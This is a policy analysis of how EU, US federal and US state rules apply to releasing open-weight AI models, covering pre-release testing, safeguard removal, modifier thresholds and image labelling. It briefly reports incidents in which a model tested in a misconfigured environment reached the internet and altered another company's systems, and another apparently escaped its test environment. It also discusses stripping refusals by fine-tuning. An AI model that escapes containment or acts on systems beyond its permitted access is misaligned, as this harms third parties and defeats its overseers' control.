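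The method of release affects this decision. Samwald and colleagues list the release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards among the sources of risk. Signatories must test the model with techniques at least as good as those of the people likely to misuse it, and check whether its safeguards withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. In practice, the developer of an open-weight model has to test a version that no longer refuses harmful requests and decide whether that version is safe to release. The provider of a closed model can rely partly on filters and control over accounts.

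Some safeguards the Code suggests, such as filters and refusal training, offer little protection once the weights are public. The developer can still remove dangerous material from the training data, give other companies safety tools, or release the model in stages. One of the Code's examples of a staged release is "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". Moonshot, whatever its reasons, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a week and a half after launching the model, but that would leave little time to learn from early use.

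Signatories must watch for signs that a released model has become too risky. Several of the suggested methods work for open weights, including rewarding people who report flaws, supporting outside research, and searching software repositories, known malware and public forums. Signatories can observe use directly only if they also run the model in their own products, in which case they must do so. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, which they can do by publishing the weights. However, evaluators are also entitled to the version with the fewest safeguards, so a developer that has published only a safer version would have to give them the other one separately.

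The Code requires providers to monitor a model until its "retirement" from the market. A closed model is retired when its provider switches it off. The Code does not settle whether an open-weight model is retired when its developer deletes its own download page but other sites still offer copies. Arguably, the model is still on the market and the developer must keep monitoring it.

Signatories of the Code must first report an incident within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm. The period begins when the signatory learns that its model was involved. An open-weight developer may never learn this, because it has no record of most use of its model. The Code partly compensates by requiring signatories to read police and media reports, research papers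 and social media, and to tell users and downstream companies how to report incidents. Signatories must include what they know in their reports and record what they don't know. These rules are workable for a well-publicised attack, but much less so for a fraud or break-in whose victims never discover which model the criminals used.

**Security.** A developer that plans to publish a model's weights must still protect them from theft before release, because its tests may show that it should not publish them. Signatories must at least consider attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. These duties end when the weights become public. The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, so a developer that publishes a strong open-weight model can relieve its competitors of these security duties for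 their weaker closed models. The exemption makes some sense because a thief would gain little by stealing a model weaker than a free one, although a stolen model could still reveal trade secrets.

The Code requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its risks become unacceptable. An open-weight developer cannot take back other people's copies, so it has to decide before release how to handle risks that it could otherwise deal with later. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability and for people getting around safeguards, and signatories must ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable". For an open-weight model, this means forecasting what people will be able to do with it, using better tools, for as long as copies circulate.

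A developer could object that nobody can make such a forecast reliably, so a strict reading would amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models. But the Code lets signatories choose and justify their own criteria, and take into account what other models on the market already allow people to do. Even so, a release would be hard to defend if the version without refusals gave substantial help with a biological weapon. Özcan and colleagues similarly want advanced models to be open where people can manage the risks responsibly, but warn that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it.

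### Models similar to ones already judged safe

The Code requires less work from signatories for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must either have been through the full risk assessment, with the report received by the Commission's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. In both cases, the signatory must know enough about the earlier model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

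The new model must then meet three conditions: the signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's apart from negligible differences, and nothing known about its design, capabilities or safeguards would materially increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the signatory does not need independent evaluators before release or have to publish summaries of its safety reports. If it qualifies for every danger the signatory has identified, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

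The rule suits developers that regularly publish models somewhat weaker than the best, because once they have fully assessed one open-weight model, they can release others of similar ability with less work. They probably cannot use a closed model as the reference for an open one, even if their benchmark scores are identical, because anyone can remove the open model's safeguards.

A company may also use another developer's model as the reference, but it needs access to all the information required for a full risk assessment, including the weights. This gives open models a potential advantage as reference models, because competitors can obtain their weights. But few open-weight developers publish enough about their training and safeguards to supply the rest of the information.

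### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a published model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the limit, even for a large model. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit is about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 1 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or about one five-thousandth of the limit. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently exceed the limit and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". It chose a proportion rather than a fixed amount because the same change takes more compute on a larger model.

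If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. In the example above, the lower figure would allow only about 80 billion tokens of fine-tuning, instead of the usual 5 trillion. A developer that publishes weights but conceals how it trained them can therefore leave its users with a much stricter limit.

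A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large change. A modifier can also push a smaller model over the systemic-risk threshold, because the compute used to train the original model counts toward the new total. DeepSeek-V3 would cross the threshold after training on about 30 trillion more tokens.

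The one-third rule relies on compute, which is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Removing a powerful model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to teach it Finnish tax law, yet it is far more dangerous. The Commission could still treat someone who removes refusals as a provider, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying question includes systemic risk. But it would gain little by demanding risk assessments from an anonymous hobbyist. The rule does spare thousands of harmless modifiers from legal duties. It also makes the original developer's tests before release more important, because they may be the only formal check on what the model can do without its refusals.

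### Models withheld from the EU

A developer outside Europe cannot always avoid these duties by keeping its model off the EU market, because another company can build the model into a product and sell that product there. The Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market and ordinarily treats the original developer as its provider.

The company selling the product becomes responsible for the model if the original developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use in the EU, and the model's integration into systems intended for the European market. A licence such as Llama 4's, which withholds some models from people and companies based in the EU, may not be enough, because it does not by itself stop an American company from building the model into an app and selling the app to Europeans.

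The rule ensures that someone is responsible for every general-purpose model in European products, but it can place the duties on a company poorly equipped to meet them. A start-up that builds on an open-weight model whose licence excludes the EU would have to summarise training data it has never seen. If the model has systemic risk, the start-up would also have to evaluate it and manage its risks as though it had trained the model itself. A company that sells in Europe therefore needs to check both what the licence allows and whether it excludes the EU before building on an open-weight model.

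## United States federal policy on releasing open models

The European Union requires developers to assess the risks of a very powerful model before publishing its weights. The United States has no federal statute that imposes a similar duty, for either open or closed models. Its federal policy therefore consists of executive orders, plans and agency reports, which a president can replace without Congress. The Biden administration studied whether to restrict the publication of weights but decided to monitor the risks. The Trump administration promotes American open models and, according to press reports, has left them out of its voluntary pre-release review.

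### From monitoring open models to promoting them

President Joe Biden addressed the release of open models in October 2023 in his main executive order on AI, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He noted that publishing the weights of powerful models could help innovation but also create security risks, because people could remove the safeguards. He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy. The inquiry covered "dual-use foundation models", roughly general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping to design a biological weapon. The definition included models with safeguards against such uses.

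The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published a report in July 2024 on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. The report compared three policies: restricting publication, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA recommended monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for future models. It based this judgment on marginal risk, the risk that publishing weights adds beyond what closed models and other tools already pose.

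NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence about models' capabilities and misuse, evaluate it, and act if the risks became too great, possibly by restricting access to some models. This approach avoids banning models on speculation, but officials have to detect dangers before a model is published, because they cannot recall it afterwards. If they learn that a model is dangerous only because criminals have used it, they can restrict only later models. Monitoring closed models could give officials earlier warning, since open models have tended to reach the same abilities some months later.

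President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, which included more than 90 policy actions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America’s AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan let developers decide whether to publish weights and called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models. The administration argued that open models could become global standards in business and research, so the United States should want the leading ones to be American. The proposed measures included better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and help for smaller businesses in adopting open models.

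Both NTIA and the Action Plan left developers free to publish, but NTIA kept the option of restricting releases if new evidence called for it, while the Action Plan made more open releases a goal. Federal support for open models has not been consistent. In August 2026 the White House published a national security technology strategy that lists 15 critical technology areas, including AI. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) found no mention of open weights or open-source software in the strategy's 24 pages. The strategy's lists are not meant to be comprehensive, so the omission does not change the policy on publication.

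### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defending government computer systems and critical infrastructure. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones.

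The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is likely to qualify. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to select. These partners get early access so that they can better secure critical infrastructure. Under the order's text, the 30 days come before this limited release, although press accounts often describe them as coming before public release.

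Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. This wording fits open weights well, since releasing a model's weights is both publication and distribution. But the clause limits only what officials can do under that section. It does not restrict their powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the government used later in June against two Anthropic models. Developers also could not sue to enforce the clause, because section 5(c) states that the order creates no enforceable rights.

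The order does not mention open models, open source or weights. It covers models based on their cyber capabilities, regardless of how developers release them, so the NSA could have designated an open-weight model under the order as written. The exemption for open models therefore comes from the framework that officials wrote afterwards.

### What is known about the August framework

The agencies completed the framework by 1 August, and officials presented it to selected companies on 4 August. The White House has not published it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and provides that nothing in it should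 be read as restricting them after their release.

Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, describes the exemption more narrowly, as applying to open models made by American companies. According to Ramkumar's sources, the framework covers closed American models that lead on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) does not limit the exemption by nationality.

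This difference hardly affects the review in practice, because Chinese companies have no reason to volunteer for it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, who calls the framework a mechanism for cooperation before release and thinks Chinese models should be handled through separate measures on access and procurement.

Under the framework, the developer of a covered model must limit its own employees' access to the model during the 30 days, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit a version as close as possible to the one they planned to release.

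The reported definition has a gap for models that start closed and become open later. Meta, for example, released Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model and plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If the framework classifies a model by how its developer first offers it, a company could avoid review by publishing the weights on the first day but would face review if it began cautiously with a closed service. If the developer's future plans count, announcing that the weights will follow might be enough for an exemption. Neither result makes much sense for security, and the press accounts do not settle which rule applies.

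The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. A review of a model's safeguards achieves little if anyone can remove them after downloading it. The administration may also want to encourage American companies to publish more models to compete with Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has publicly said the administration is looking for ways to build up American open source and make it the world's preferred choice, which fits the second reason.

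The exemption of open-weight models from the White House's voluntary testing framework may be temporary. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), in the Daily Signal, reports that officials told companies at the 4 August meetings that they were considering adding these models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) also reports that open-weight models could face review later if they became much more capable. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift* then reported that the White House was preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the tests. The White House had still not released the framework's text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether it had done so.

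The framework's secrecy is a particular problem for open-model developers, who have to rely on an exemption they cannot read and that officials could withdraw without public notice. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the meetings at which it previewed the text. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. There is good reason to keep the NSA's cyber tests secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them, but that reason does not apply to the rule on whether open models are covered.

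### The industry case against restrictions

In July 2026, before officials had finished the framework, a senior administration official left open the possibility of further executive action on open models to address concerns about China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). American companies worried that restrictions on Chinese models would extend to open models in general.

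More than 200 companies and organisations responded on 24 July with a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI also signed, but Anthropic did not. The letter makes a general case for open weights and does not discuss the pre-release review.

Part of the case for open weights is economic. Organisations that build on them do not have to pay a leading company's prices for every task, and competition extends beyond model developers to companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications.

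The security argument is more relevant to the exemption. The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses first. Open weights let many teams do this work and examine the models themselves. If a country relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure, and outsiders may not notice when one fails or is breached.

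The letter recommends that policymakers give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also calls for targeted laws to address unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, which it distinguishes from the ordinary distillation many developers use to improve their own models.

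These are good reasons to let developers publish weights and strong reasons against a ban, but they bear less on whether a developer should test a model first. The signatories themselves praise "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", and a defender loses little if government testing delays a model's release by a month. A developer can support both open weights and testing, as OpenAI has. In June it called for a binding national framework with mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. It signed the letter in July.

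A better argument for the exemption is that small developers may find the review burdensome and hard to refuse. A large company can spare staff for a month of secure access and logging more easily than a start-up can. Industry executives also told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, especially if safety problems emerged later, so a small developer might reasonably prefer a clear exemption. However, the framework reportedly already leaves out many companies with less advanced systems, so including open models would affect only the few developers whose models lead in cyber capability.

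### The case for reviewing open models too

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea. But in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that the industry campaign went too far. He thinks the companies had a good case against restrictions on open models, but that the exemption from safety review they ended up with needs its own justification. In his view, any reason to supervise the safety of closed models applies equally to open ones, because publishing the weights is a separate business decision that does not make a model safer.

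MacCarthy's main example is Meta. An outside testing company misconfigured the environment for a cybersecurity test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, about four weeks after making the model publicly available. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt version 1.2 from the same tests just because Meta plans to publish its weights. He also cites a report by security researchers that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

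MacCarthy argues that testing an open model is worthwhile even though users can remove its safeguards. He says people can also strip safety features from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation, and that developers should not leave safeguards out just because users might remove them. His argument is only partly convincing, because a company can still supervise fine-tuning that it offers on its own servers.

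The June order suggests a better reply, which is that the NSA's tests remain useful even if users later remove the model's refusals, because they measure what the model can do in cyberspace. The government could warn the operators of power grids and banks, and its trusted partners could use the model to find and repair weaknesses before anyone else had it. This head start is arguably more valuable for an open-weight model, because once it is released, attackers have a copy that no company can monitor or switch off.

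How much the exemption matters depends on how officials define a covered model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. If "state-of-the-art" means the best models available at the time, the leading open-weight models would currently fall short and escape review even without the exemption. If the NSA instead sets a fixed level of capability, an open model could reach that level within months of the first closed model, and only the exemption would keep it out of review. The order refers to a "threshold", which fits a fixed level better, but the threshold may be classified along with the tests.

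MacCarthy wants Congress to go beyond voluntary testing by making assessments mandatory for open and closed models, and he wants the government to ban models that fail. He thinks a ban could work through hosting sites and cloud companies, and that applying the same conditions to foreign models would give the United States more leverage in safety talks with China. A ban would need much stronger justification than a test, because a mistake could keep a useful model from everyone rather than delay its developer by a few weeks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, has also criticized the present exemption, telling Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese companies.

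### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

Leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, in October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer suggest granting it as an incentive for companies to publish weights. A company that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

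The proposal responds to a weakness in American open releases, which are voluntary and irregular. Businesses that want to build on open weights cannot know whether an American company will publish another model next year, which is one reason many choose Qwen or DeepSeek. The leading American companies do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The proposal predicts that regular releases would let many hosts compete to run the same American models, which would push prices down towards the cost of computing.

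Unlike the August framework, this arrangement would test open models before release, and participation would be voluntary. It would also give companies a benefit that depends on publication, while a mandatory test would only add to their costs. A loose definition of "capable" would let a company qualify by publishing a small, outdated model, while a strict one might make the safe harbour unattractive. The evaluators would face pressure from both sides, because a failed evaluation would delay a release the public had been promised. Since the condition binds only companies that want antitrust protection, other developers could still publish weights without an evaluation.

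### How the FRONTIER Act would treat open weights

The main bill in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would introduce duties that apply to open models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead its sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* record listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliated companies:

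| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a covered model | Publish a transparency report before or at release; report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a risk framework, undergo an annual audit and register with the Commerce Department |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed independent organisation to assess whether its precautions are adequate |

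These provisions contain no exemption for open models, and neither does the sponsors' overview of the whole bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes publishing its weights. It also gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A company that first offered a closed model and later published its weights could therefore have to issue a second transparency report, with the results of any new risk assessment. The duties apply to both open and closed releases, which deals with the gap in the August framework.

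A developer must disclose its risk assessments and their results in the transparency report, but it does not need permission to publish the weights and can do so on the same day. The independent organisations would assess the largest developers continuously and report at least every six months. The sponsors' summary does not mention any requirement for these organisations to approve a release in advance.

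The bill's definition of catastrophic risk could affect how developers justify publishing weights. It excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's open-weight model, to show that its own model adds nothing new. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, lets a provider take into account what other models on the market already allow. The American rule prevents developers from using each release to justify the next. However, the definition also refers to weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a model anyone can download is publicly available.

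The bill does not make clear when fine-tuning an open model counts as training a new one. It counts the compute used for the original training run plus any fine-tuning a developer applies to an earlier model. Under a literal reading, someone who downloaded a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it slightly might have "trained" a new frontier model and would need to publish a transparency report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The sponsors probably did not intend to cover hobbyists. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write criteria for substantial modifications, but it has no equivalent of the EU's one-third test for modifiers.

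For now, the compute threshold probably matters more than these definitions. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well below the limit of 10^26. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach the limit only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, more than four times the 36 trillion assumed in the estimate above. The bill might therefore miss the strongest open-weight models now available. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the bill might miss more models if developers learned to build equally capable ones with less compute.

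Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could challenge the order at an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it. Such an order could stop a company from publishing weights or, if they were already published, make it remove its own download page. However, the power described in the summary applies to frontier developers, so it would not obviously extend to other sites that host copies or to people who already have them.

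The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on some of the same subjects. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan included a broader three-year ban on state laws about AI development. The contents list of that draft, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), includes support for the maintainers of critical open-source software and a report on the security of model weights, data centres and open source.

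## Open models in the laws of American states

California and New York have both enacted safety laws for companies that train the most powerful models. These laws mainly require large companies to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, and neither has a general exemption for developers that publish their weights. California's labelling law for AI-generated images, video and audio affects many more open models, because it has applied to developers of any size since September 2026.

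### SB 1047 and responsibility for other people's copies

In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to assess these models and determine that they did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024).

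Open-model developers objected most to the clauses on shutdown and derivatives. The bill required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a model, as quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. A developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so a broad reading of this duty would have made it impossible to publish weights. The bill also required the developer to take precautions against harm from models derived from its own, including versions that other people had fine-tuned.

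Wiener narrowed both clauses before the bill passed. The shutdown duty was limited to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, which answered that objection. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become responsible for the result in place of the original developer. The EU's one-third test gives almost the same threshold for a model trained with 10^26 operations.

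This second amendment helped open-model developers less, because dangerous changes can take little computing power. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would use less than a seventy-thousandth of the computing power set as the bill's limit. The original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent harm from changes on that scale, including training the model not to refuse requests. That is a demanding standard for a company that publishes weights, though it resembles the EU code's requirement to test a model against people who try to remove its safeguards.

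Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The reasons The Hill quoted from his message concern the size of models, not their openness. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might reassure people too much, since smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous or worse. The bill's opponents in the open-source community wanted the veto, but this reasoning does not favour them, because a law designed to catch small, dangerous models would cover far more of what universities, start-ups and hobbyists publish.

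### SB 53: disclosure by the largest developers

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but relies mostly on disclosure. According to the law firm Steptoe, earlier proposals would have added a "kill switch" and third-party audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. The legislature partly accepted Newsom's point about smaller models, stating in its findings that they might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

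California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which train models above the threshold. All of them must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. It must state the model's intended uses, its languages and types of output, any general restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the developer. An ordinary model card can serve as the report, and many open-model developers already publish one with their weights.

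A "large frontier developer" had annual revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. It must also:

- publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and review it every year;
- summarise its risk assessments for each new model in the transparency report, including the results and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.

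A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control. An attack by a hacker who uses an open-weight model as a tool and supervises each step may therefore fall outside the definition, even though this is one of the more likely ways to misuse such a model.

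Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment under California's SB 53, which defines the term in the same words as the federal FRONTIER Act bill. California does not require developers to get permission before deploying a model, or forbid them to release one that their own assessment shows to be dangerous. However, a large developer must follow its published framework, which has to explain how it reviews risks and safeguards before deployment. A company that promised in its framework to withhold dangerous weights and then published them could face a penalty.

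The framework must also cover the security of "unreleased model weights". A duty to secure all weights, not only unreleased ones, would have conflicted with publishing them.

The law is less clear about a model that starts closed and becomes open later. A developer must issue a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, and publishing the weights does not change the model. A company could therefore argue that its report on the closed service was enough, although the risks are different once users can remove the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act bill treats the release of weights as a possible substantial modification.

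Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One type of incident is unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury. This category has little effect on openly licensed models, because modifying them is usually authorised. The developer must still report harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and deaths or injuries from a loss of control over the model. However, as under the EU's code, it may never learn that someone's private copy was involved.

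Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only from large frontier developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained an open-weight model above the threshold would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but would not face this penalty for failing to do so. The law also lets employees who report dangers sue frontier developers of any size that retaliate against them.

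Someone who fine-tunes published weights is probably exempt from all of this. The law counts the computing power used in the original training when deciding whether the modified model is a frontier model. But a frontier developer must be someone who has "used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power, which most naturally means their own. This protects hobbyists better than the wording of the FRONTIER Act bill does. It would also let a wealthy company take an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, remove its refusals cheaply and publish the result without becoming a frontier developer.

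California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider the views of the open-source community and whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Outsiders can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but they still need the number of training tokens to estimate its training compute.

### New York's RAISE Act

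New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 (Baker Botts, *March 2026*, 2026), after agreeing with legislative leaders on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

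| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as agreed at signing |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
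| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

For a company that publishes weights, New York's law differs in practice mainly in its shorter reporting deadline and higher penalty for repeated violations. A developer that learns from a news report that its model has caused serious harm would have to report the incident to New York within three days of determining that it occurred. Ordinary fine-tuning should not bring someone under New York's main duties, since few people who do it have revenue above $500 million.

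New York's original bill also addressed when a developer should be responsible for harm that someone else causes with its model, which California's law leaves mostly open. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. An open-weight developer could have argued that a particular attack by a stranger was not probable. The state could have replied that the developer should have expected it because people routinely remove refusals from published models.

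### Labels and open licences

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, passed in 2024) has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to put a hidden, machine-readable label in the images, video and audio that their systems produce, and to offer a free tool for checking it. The label states the developer, the system and the time of creation. Text needs no label, so the act has little effect on most open language models, but it matters a great deal for open image generators.

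California wants to reduce scams, political disinformation and sexual deepfakes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for legislators, notes that people have used open-source models to make apps that turn photographs into fake nude images, including images of children. Labels can help newsrooms and social media sites recognise synthetic images, but they do less for the victims of these apps, because someone making such images has good reason to use a system that doesn't add labels.

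The original act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately, removed that threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. A student who publishes a fine-tuned image model could be covered. The penalty for developers is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a month of non-compliance could cost $150,000.

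The act is easier to apply to a website than to a file of weights. A developer may use someone else's checking tool but must make it clearly accessible through its own system's user interface, and a set of weights has no interface. The label must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but people who run a model themselves can often delete the code that adds it. SB 1000 applies the labelling duty only "to the extent it is technically feasible". The sensible reading is that an open-model developer must supply working labels but need not guarantee that nobody will disable them, though a court could expect more.

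The original act required a developer to revoke the licence of anyone it knew had removed the labelling function. A June 2026 draft of SB 1000 kept a similar duty and gave the developer 72 hours to terminate the licence. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, objected, as did Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that people can safely build on each other's work, and that the law already applied directly to anyone who modified and deployed a system. They proposed that developers should only have to inform downstream users through their documentation.

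Kühn (2026) disputed this in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, written on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. He argued that the widely used generative AI systems were not free software anyway. Permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add terms, including a termination clause. The GPL, a family of licences that require modified versions to stay free, already ends the rights of users who break its terms. It also forbids people from distributing software when another legal obligation conflicts with the licence.

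Kühn is right that a developer could have written a licence to comply with the draft. But a developer that added a termination clause to the MIT licence would no longer offer the unrestricted permission that makes it useful, and people building on the model would risk losing their rights. In his claim about existing systems, Kühn also overlooks image models released under Apache 2.0, including one from Black Forest Labs. The coalition had the better argument on this clause, since the state could pursue the person who removed the labels without making the original developer cancel a licence.

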